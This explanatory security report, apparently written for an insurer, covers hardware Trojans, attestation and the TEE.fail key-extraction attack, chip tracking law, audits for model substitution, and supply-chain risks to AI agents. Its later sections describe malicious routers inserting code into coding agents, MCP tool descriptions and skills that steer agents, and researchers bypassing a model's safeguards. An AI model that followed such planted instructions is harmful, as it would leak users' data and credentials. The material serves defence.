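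The error rate is a useful first clue to whether memory errors come from a fault or an attack. In Meta's run, GPU memory failures interrupted training 72 times, or once for every 34 years of a single GPU's operation. GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Meta's H100s use different memory, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is enormous. A single error is much more likely to come from a fault than an attack. A dozen in one day could come from either, because a failing card also produces errors in bursts.

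The operator can then move the suspect program to another card and run a memory test on the old one. Errors that follow the program are strong evidence of an attack, while errors on the old card during the test suggest a defect. If errors stop in both places, the cause remains unclear, because cards differ so much in which bits flip that an attacker might have to start again on the new one.

This method depends on error counts that an attacker can partly evade. The GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues explains that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. The error that ECC failed to detect was counted as corrected.

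Wrong arithmetic isn't recorded in any error count, so the operator has to look for it in the results. The insurer could run a fixed calculation with a known answer on each GPU every night. The test needs settings that force the same order of operations every time, or ordinary rounding differences would look like faults. A chip that repeatedly gets the same calculation wrong is almost certainly defective. To check for flipped bits in the weights, the insurer could compare the copy in GPU memory with the file on disk, since the weights shouldn't change while the assistant is answering letters. A difference would prove corruption but not show its cause, and reloading the model would correct it whatever the cause.

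Some GPUs can help detect tampering by producing a signed report of their own state, called an attestation, but this check can also fail for harmless reasons. NVIDIA warns that with certain driver versions, an H100 may fail attestation simply because it has repaired part of its own memory. A security team could then investigate a healthy card, or dismiss a real attack because it assumed a repair had caused the failure. NVIDIA's newer drivers handle repaired cards correctly, so updating the driver fixes this problem.

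## Hidden functions in chips, and hardware that reports its own state

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden alteration to a chip or circuit board. Like a backdoor in a model's weights, it stays inactive until something triggers it. It can then, for example, leak a key, give a program extra privileges or stop the chip. A company can delete a suspicious model in seconds, but the only sure remedy for a Trojan is to replace the chip.

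Other hardware problems can look like hidden functions. Rowhammer is an unintended flaw that causes memory to leak charge. A counterfeit is an old, failed or inferior chip relabeled and sold as a better one, usually just for money. A management controller lets an administrator restart a server from another country, but its maker documents this remote-control feature and the operator can keep the controller on a closed network.

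Undocumented circuits are harder to classify. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip with military and industrial uses. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that the circuit was for factory testing. If so, it was a badly protected feature rather than a Trojan, though an attacker with the right key could have used it much as they would a Trojan.

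### Where a Trojan could enter

Engineers describe a chip in code, and software turns the code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. Most designs include ready-made circuits from other companies, called licensed blocks. A foundry makes the chip from the layout, and other companies package it, mount it on a board and ship it.

| Stage | Who could alter the chip | Chips affected | What could reveal it |
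|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An engineer, or someone who tampers with the design software | Every chip of that model | A review of the design files |
| Licensed blocks | The block's supplier | Every chip that contains the block | A review of the block, if the supplier allows one |
| Fabrication | Someone at the foundry | Every chip from the altered production run | Images of a finished chip, compared with the layout |
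| Assembly | The packaging or board company | Usually a batch | X-rays, or comparison with a board known to be good |
| Shipping | Anyone who intercepts the delivery | A few chosen units | Damaged seals, or inspection on arrival |

Comparing a chip with its layout cannot detect a Trojan that is already in the layout. The buyer would also need access to the layout, which chip designers guard closely.

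Ordinary factory tests check for broken transistors and wrong results. They work because a defect usually affects many inputs, but they miss a well-chosen trigger, as tests of a backdoored model do, because very few inputs activate it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### What laboratories have shown

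*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), by Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan, shows that an attacker can compromise a processor by adding one tiny circuit. The team acted as a dishonest foundry and hid the circuit in an open-source processor. The circuit contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and loses charge over time. Ordinary programs switch that wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but the attacker's program switches it often enough, and the circuit then flips the bit that gives a program full control of the processor.

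The team had the processor manufactured, and the attack worked on the real chips. None of the standard test programs activated it. But the team chose a small processor whose layout it knew completely, so the experiment shows that such a Trojan is feasible, not that anyone has used one.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested whether inspectors can find small alterations to chips, using four chips made with 90- to 28-nanometre processes. One team secretly changed the layout files in 40 places, so that the untouched chips no longer matched them. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million small circuits.

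That is encouraging, but the three misses were on the most modern chip, and leading AI chips have much finer features and tens of billions of transistors. The inspection also destroys the chip, because inspectors have to remove its layers to photograph them.

### How few cases anyone has confirmed

The most famous and most disputed allegation came from Bloomberg, which reported in October 2018 that Chinese spies had put tiny extra chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* repeated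 the allegation in November 2026 without mentioning the denials.

The evidence of tampering during shipping is stronger. An internal NSA document that journalists published in 2014 describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on. It concerns network equipment going to a few chosen targets, not computer chips in general.

Publicly confirmed Trojans inside commercial chips are extremely rare, and none is publicly known in an AI accelerator. This is only limited reassurance, because few people can look for one and an intelligence agency that found one might keep quiet. Still, an attacker who can use a stolen password or a known firmware flaw has little reason to bribe someone at a foundry, so the insurer should worry about stolen passwords and firmware flaws first.

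### Remote attestation, step by step

A tenant cannot photograph the transistors in a rented server, but it can ask the server's chips for an attestation, which covers their identity and the software loaded on them. The details vary between products, but the usual procedure is this:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a private root key that ordinary software cannot read. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key.
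2. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory computes a hash of the first firmware before running it. That firmware does the same for the next program, and so on. The chip combines the hashes into one running record.
3. The insurer's software sends a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge together with the record, using a key that the root key certifies.
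5. The insurer's software checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It confirms that the maker has not revoked the key, then compares the record with a list of approved values.

The running record works because each new value depends on everything before it:

R′ = H(R, H(program)),

where R is the old record, R′ is the new one and H is the hash function. Malicious software can add to the record but cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the chip. The fresh challenge prevents an attacker from sending an old report that the chip signed before the tampering. If every check passes, the insurer can release the key that decrypts its adapter or its customers' letters.

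A Trojan in the circuits, a Rowhammer attack after start-up, or an undiscovered flaw in approved firmware would leave the record unchanged. The list of approved values also needs upkeep, because a legitimate firmware update changes the hash and an insurer using last month's list would reject a healthy server.

Attestation matters most in confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is meant to protect data even from whoever runs the server, according to Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail*. An insurer could use one to process medical reports without letting the cloud company read them.

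### TEE.fail: a $1,000 attack on the signing keys

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed how to break this protection on current servers. According to SecurityWeek, they placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the data passing through. They used a home-made logic analyser, second-hand parts and riser boards, CyberInsider reported, and the set-up cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

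The data was encrypted, but the same value at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches a program use a secret key can therefore see when values repeat and gradually work out the key.

The team used this method to extract keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. According to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025), these in some cases included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The team then ran AI programs without TEE protection while passing the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing.

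The keys came from the central processors, not from Nvidia's GPUs. A GPU's protection can fail this way partly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the central processor's TEE for memory isolation and code verification, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out. A customer who checks only the GPU's report therefore leaves part of the protection unchecked.

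SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both treat physical attacks as outside their products' security guarantees, and Thiergart and colleagues confirm that commercial threat models generally exclude such attacks.

The vendors' position is reasonable for customers who mainly worry about remote hackers, few of whom can open a server in a locked data centre. It is much less reasonable for customers who bought confidential computing to protect their data from the data centre's own staff, including a technician with an afternoon and $1,000 to spend.

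An attacker with a stolen key can also make fake machines elsewhere pass as genuine until the maker revokes the key. The insurer can limit this risk by accepting reports only from the machines it rents, and by asking who has physical access to them.

### Testing a sample before acceptance

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out what an AI lab would need to resist attacks by the most capable states. The March 2026 draft covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts with budgets of up to $1 billion. Under the draft, labs would assess a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testers should check that memory isolation blocks access by the host computer, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

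These tests check whether security features work, but none of them checks for hidden circuits. The general NIST rule that the draft builds on does mention X-rays and physical inspection. The draft also calls for labs to write the security features into their contracts while the chip is being designed, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

The draft gives no sample size, but the formula for backdoor tests also applies here. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery have been altered and inspection always detects an altered chip, inspecting 50 randomly chosen chips has a 39% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance takes 299 inspections, the same number as for a trigger in one prompt in 100. If inspection detects only half of the altered chips examined, a 95% chance takes 598.

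The tests in the SL5 draft leave the chip intact, so a lab could automate them and run them on every chip. Imaging destroys the chip, so a sample of 299 would cost about $9 million in chips alone, assuming a round $30,000 per chip. That is 3% of the price of a 10,000-chip order, but more than most buyers' entire budget.

How well random sampling works depends on how many chips were altered. If a foundry altered every chip, imaging one would expose the attack if the inspectors recognised the change. If someone intercepted the delivery and altered a single chip out of 10,000, a sample of 299 would miss it 97% of the time. Seals, trusted couriers and a check of every unit's identity on arrival protect against that attack better than a larger sample would. The insurer owns no GPUs, so it can only ask its cloud company which of these precautions the company takes.

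### China's accusation about the H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 raised all these questions but produced almost no technical evidence. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, was planning a bill to track AI chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reported that Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

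On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited the American proposals and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later it added that they had no kill switches and should never have them.

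The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function, and a proposal in Congress to add a feature is not evidence that the feature already exists. But outsiders could not verify Nvidia's denial, because testing cannot prove that a chip contains no Trojan. Foster's claim and Nvidia's can both be true, since a chip that can sign a statement of its identity has most of what a location check needs, even if the company runs no service that uses that ability.

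### How to tell where a chip is

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses such signatures. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means the chip is at most

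d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

away. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 25.

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away, because busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign also add delay. The method shows roughly which country a chip is in, and it works only if the signing key is still inside the chip.

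Nvidia now sells a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot switch a GPU off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that attestation is available for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper chips.

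At first the software was optional, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify location.

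### The Chip Security Act

The bill that worried China's regulator has become less strict. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip for export. A House committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. Huizenga's later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the annual defence bill, allows a year and a choice of methods. Exporters could rely on site inspections, statements by a reliable company that it still controls the chips, or signals to a landmark server. The Commerce Department could waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security.

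The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a block on use outside a given area) or physical changes to hardware. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, described an earlier version of this clause as ensuring that the mechanisms don't affect how chips work. The June wording is weaker than that description because it doesn't expressly forbid a kill switch.

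Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Act, with few changes, to the final defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

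### Are location checks worth having?

Location checks are worthwhile only if smuggling is large enough to matter, a check can reveal it, smugglers cannot cheaply fake the result, and honest users lose little.

The first is probably true. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia calls the known diversion insignificant, but this is a comparison with the computing capacity China already has, not an estimate of how much was smuggled. Because smugglers hide their trade, the known cases are only a minimum.

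A location check can show where a chip is, but not who controls or uses it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the original bill, notes that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. A Chinese firm can also rent chips abroad without moving any. A missing response may only mean that a chip is switched off or on a closed network. If 2% of 100,000 legitimately held chips don't respond for these reasons, officials have 2,000 cases to investigate. Checks are useful for choosing which sites to inspect, but they cannot replace inspections.

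TEE.fail matters most to the risk of faked results. A smuggler has physical possession of the chip and can spend weeks attacking it, so an assurance that excludes physical attacks excludes the main opponent. A smuggler who extracted the signing key could use a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond to checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Nobody has shown this for Nvidia's GPU keys, and a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip if each had its own key. The premise may hold for now, and the June text sensibly requires regular estimates of what it would cost to defeat the checks.

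It is also unclear whether the industry thinks the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later it decided to require tracking from some customers, which suggests that Foster was right about feasibility.

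The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could exploit a tracking feature to locate chips in military or government systems. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper let the government read messages, while a location check needs only a signature and a timer. But monitoring software on every server adds another dependency, and the March theft of LiteLLM's credentials began with a security tool.

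Location checks seem worth trying if they use existing signatures and can't change what a chip does. Such checks add a modest risk and would catch careless smugglers but not determined ones.

### Why disabling a chip is different

Supporters of a disabling feature point out that a location check can find a smuggled chip but cannot stop anyone from using it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting. If smugglers couldn't copy or bypass the licences, smuggled chips would soon be worthless, and there would be little reason to smuggle them.

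The objection is that the feature would also work on honest owners' chips. An attacker who gained control of it could shut down chips in hospitals and power companies as easily as those held by smugglers. A government could do the same in a trade dispute, which would justify China's complaint about the H20. And if the feature were in the hardware, a flaw in it could last as long as the chip.

A licence that expires is safer than a remote "off" command, because an attacker has to block renewals for a while before any chips stop. How long depends on the design. Suppose licences last 30 days and chips renew them only on the last day. If the renewal service fails for three days, about 10% of chips stop. If chips instead renew with 15 days left, none stop until the failure has lasted 15 days.

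Renewing licences early protects against accidents but not against a deliberate refusal to renew, and a smuggler could still run a chip with a forged licence. A disabling feature therefore needs much stronger evidence in its favour than a location check, and nobody has yet published a large-scale test of a disabling feature on AI chips. If such a law passes, the insurer should ask its cloud company how long the GPUs would keep running without a renewal, and who could refuse one.

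## Models and tools reached through someone else's service

The insurer can hash its downloaded model and, on suitable hardware, get a report of the software loaded on a rented chip. It can't do either for the hosted model, because the lab keeps the weights and returns only text. A reply usually includes the model's name, but whoever runs the service can put any name there.

### Why a hosted model's answers change

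Labs usually sell dated versions of a model alongside a general name that points to the newest one. An insurer that requests a dated version can test the next one before switching. But the insurer has only the supplier's promise that the dated version won't change, and the supplier can change the service around the weights without changing the version's name.

Such a change can be accidental. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. The company later reported that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company's routine evaluations missed the error, which took about a month to fix.

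| What happened | Who did it | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | The lab | Its own test letters, before it switches |
| Silent change | The lab or a hosting company, perhaps by accident | New answers to a fixed set of prompts, compared with saved ones |
| Substitution by a cheaper model | A hosting company or reseller | The service's answers, compared with those of a trusted copy |
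| Tampering | An intermediary between the insurer and the lab | Very little, unless the lab signs its answers |

### Testing identity from answers alone

A service's answers can differ from those of a reference copy even when both run the same model, so checking for an exact match fails as a test of which model the service runs. Models generate text partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, rounding and software differences can change the output. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

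A tester can instead collect many answers from each side and compare the two distributions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the gap as

D = S(R, R) + S(A, A) − 2S(R, A),

where S is the average similarity of two answers, R stands for the reference copy and A for the service. Suppose the insurer asks both for the cause of a loss in one word. The reference copy answers "flood" 80% of the time and "leak" 20%, while the service splits 60% to 40%. If identical answers score 1 and different ones 0, the three averages are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.56, so D is 0.08. Two copies of the same model would give about 0. For longer answers, the researchers counted the positions at which two answers had the same token.

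Because chance alone produces some gap, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the tester reports a difference.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as GPT-3.5 did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. The endpoint's answers were also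 unusually uniform, which a different randomness setting could explain.

Cai and colleagues then looked for ways a dishonest provider could pass the test. When only 20% of the answers came from a lower-precision copy, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, so an auditor should use prompts that look like ordinary work. Asking the model its name is nearly useless, because a hidden instruction can dictate the answer.

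Newer tests handle partial substitution better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising the reference copy finds it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers with very high scores. The test adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers with z above 3. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never did so in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In TokenRhythm's own comparison, Gao and colleagues' method had no power against 10% substitution,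 but TokenRhythm had adapted that method to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, weekly audits of an honest service would raise three or four false alarms a year. Audits can also detect real differences that don't involve fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identified models by asking them for random numbers and strings, and could tell providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs that sold the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to differences in numerical precision and low-level software. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the audit and question the supplier, not to accuse it of fraud.

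The insurer has no reference copy of the model to check against, because the lab doesn't publish the weights. The insurer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the lab's own service, or this month's answers with last month's. Comparing answers over time can reveal a change, but it can't show that the service ever ran the right model.

### What unofficial resellers deliver

Suppose a manager at the insurer finds a website that sells the same hosted model for less. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three resellers, with a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers match most closely. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

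Chance cannot explain this, because when the researchers ran the tool on endpoints they controlled, it wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases, or fewer than one in every 24. It missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 19% for Gao and colleagues' test in the same trial.

It is less certain which models the resellers were serving. The tool matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly score so high. The tool may have picked the nearest entry in its database because the true model was missing, or the reseller may have switched between models.

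A matching fingerprint does not guarantee matching performance either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suggest that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The insurer should therefore test both which model a service seems to use and how well it handles claims letters. The study found no link between price and quality, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one.

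API gateways, which offer many models through one account, showed similar problems. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten of them in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Their classifier identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and four were at 71% or below. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied, and one charged 62.8% more.

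A reseller may also use stolen keys to deliver the right model, like the illegal service that Google's researchers described. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that Unit 42 calls this "token jacking" and had found victims who lost millions of dollars before they noticed. The stolen access reaches buyers through proxies known as "transfer stations". Testing the model's identity would not warn the buyer, because the answers come from the genuine model. However, the service could stop as soon as the victim cancels the key.

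### Intermediaries that read and rewrite traffic

A router is a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers. Ordinary web encryption protects the customer's connection to the router and the router's connection to the provider, but the router processes the requests and responses unencrypted. It can copy a medical report on its way to the provider, or change the bank account number in a draft letter on its way back.

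In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers, collected 400 free ones and ran a coding agent through each in an isolated environment. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted, and one used a planted key to steal cryptocurrency.

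About 2% of the routers therefore tampered with code, and one case among 28 paid routers is too few to show whether paid routers are safer. The figure doesn't apply to established cloud companies, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and online communities. Within that market it is a minimum. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes two malicious routers that a short trial would have missed. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking, and only on projects in two programming languages.

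An honest router operator can also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy routers, and other operators soon began sending their customers' traffic through them. Those customers had chosen only the first router and had no way to see the others. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

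If the lab signed each answer, the customer could detect tampering, but a signature wouldn't stop a router from copying what it reads. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs the commands its models send to agents.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside attested hardware, so that customers can verify its code and only the protected part handles readable text. The design blocked all four attacks in the researchers' tests. Cai and colleagues suggest protecting the model itself the same way, which they found cut output by less than 3% on a busy server. The customer would have evidence of which weights are running, without needing a reference copy. But the TEE.fail attack worked against this kind of hardware for someone with physical access, which a dishonest provider has to its own servers. For now, the insurer's best protection is to buy directly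 from the lab or a large cloud company. The insurer's own gateway is still an intermediary, but the insurer can inspect and update it.

### Components an agent chooses while it works

Suppose the insurer turns its assistant into an agent that can check weather records, book repairers and write small programs to analyse a claim. The agent may add dependencies that nobody at the insurer has chosen.

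An MCP server is a connector that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol and describes each tool in ordinary language. *Securing the AI Agent* points out that the model treats this description as trusted, so a malicious description can steer the agent even if the tool's code is clean. An update can also make the code itself malicious. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector for sending email. Its first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, though nobody knows how many of those downloads led to real use.

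An agent can also download skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. In early 2026 Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones, a count that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also cites. That is 12%, so an agent that picked five at random would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one, though real users favour popular skills, which may be safer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. Checking hashes doesn't help, because the harm is in what the instructions mean.

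Models also invent package names. If an attacker registers a name that models often invent, an agent that invents the same name can install the attacker's code. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 programs written by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names in those programs, 19.7% did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When prompts that had produced an invented name were repeated, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts, so an attacker can predict which names to register. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make this mistake less often.

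An inventory made before deployment cannot list these components, because the agent chooses them based on the letters it receives. A storm claim might lead it to load a weather connector, and a disputed invoice might lead it to load a package that reads scanned tables. The insurer can record each component's name, version and hash as the agent loads it, which helps after an incident but doesn't prevent one.

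An allow-list prevents some attacks because the agent can load only what a person has approved. It stops all invented packages unless someone approves one by mistake. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a list of approved web domains and packages blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But when the attacker put the malicious file on an approved domain, every attack got through. The list also needs to specify exact versions, because a list without them would have admitted the malicious release of postmark-mcp. The insurer can't pin the version of a connector that runs on someone else's server, so the connector's owner can change it at any time.

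Isolation limits the damage from whatever the allow-list misses. The insurer could run each task in a temporary environment with no stored passwords, read-only access to one customer's file, and network connections only to approved addresses. A malicious skill could still misuse that file, but it could not open other customers' files or pay a claim. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks and giving them more freedom only as controls improve. The insurer could let the agent suggest a repairer for some months before letting it book one.

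### Data that suppliers hold

Every hosted model, router and connector receives some of the insurer's data. EU data protection law requires a contract with any supplier that processes personal data on the insurer's behalf, and the contract must cover security, subcontractors, audits, and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends. The insurer can add terms on model training, storage periods and notice of incidents, but it can check few of these promises itself.

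| What the contract can require | What the insurer can verify |
|---|---|
| No training on customers' letters | Almost nothing; a later model that repeats a unique planted phrase would be strong evidence of a breach |
| Deletion after 30 days | That it can no longer retrieve the data, but not that every backup is gone |
| Only named subcontractors | The supplier's list, and an auditor's report on a sample of its systems |
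| Processing only in the EU | The address it connects to, but usually not where the supplier sends the data next |
| Notice of a breach within 24 hours | Whether notices arrive, but not whether the supplier has missed or hidden a breach |

A contract is of little use to an insurer that cannot enforce it. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the study appeared. Even a reliable supplier may be unable to delete data as promised. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve records that it would normally have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered many business customers until September. It did not affect customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI never stored their data, so an agreement not to store data is stronger than a promise to delete it later.

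The insurer can also test for leaks as Liu and colleagues did, by planting something that only a thief would use, such as a fictitious customer with a unique email address. Any message to that address would show that someone had leaked or misused the data, but the absence of messages would prove very little. Sending less data is a more dependable precaution. The gateway can replace names, policy numbers and bank details with placeholders before a letter leaves the insurer, then restore them in the draft. Medical details are harder to remove because answering the letter often requires them, so the insurer could use its own model for those letters.

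## Losing access to models, cloud services and chips

Customers can lose access to a component even if it is genuine, unaltered and free of known flaws. In June 2026, customers of the AI lab Anthropic lost access to its two most advanced models in one evening, although nobody had attacked either model. As in any outage, the insurer would need a substitute it had already tested.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

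Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality.

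ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that both models were offline that night. Even a customer who heard about the order when Anthropic did would have had at most a few hours on a Friday evening to switch.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so the older Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every tool that called the withdrawn models, including those that reached them through an alias or automatic routing. Systems that always adopt the newest model were the most exposed, since they could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. An insurer that had pinned a dated version of an older model would have seen no change. The article also warned that a company might have to validate the substitute and check its promises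 to customers before switching.

Buying Fable 5 from a second seller didn't protect customers from losing access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the model on their clouds, and access there had to be re-enabled too, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same in its own tests. The government's letter gave no details to compare with those results. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic while the controls were in place to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

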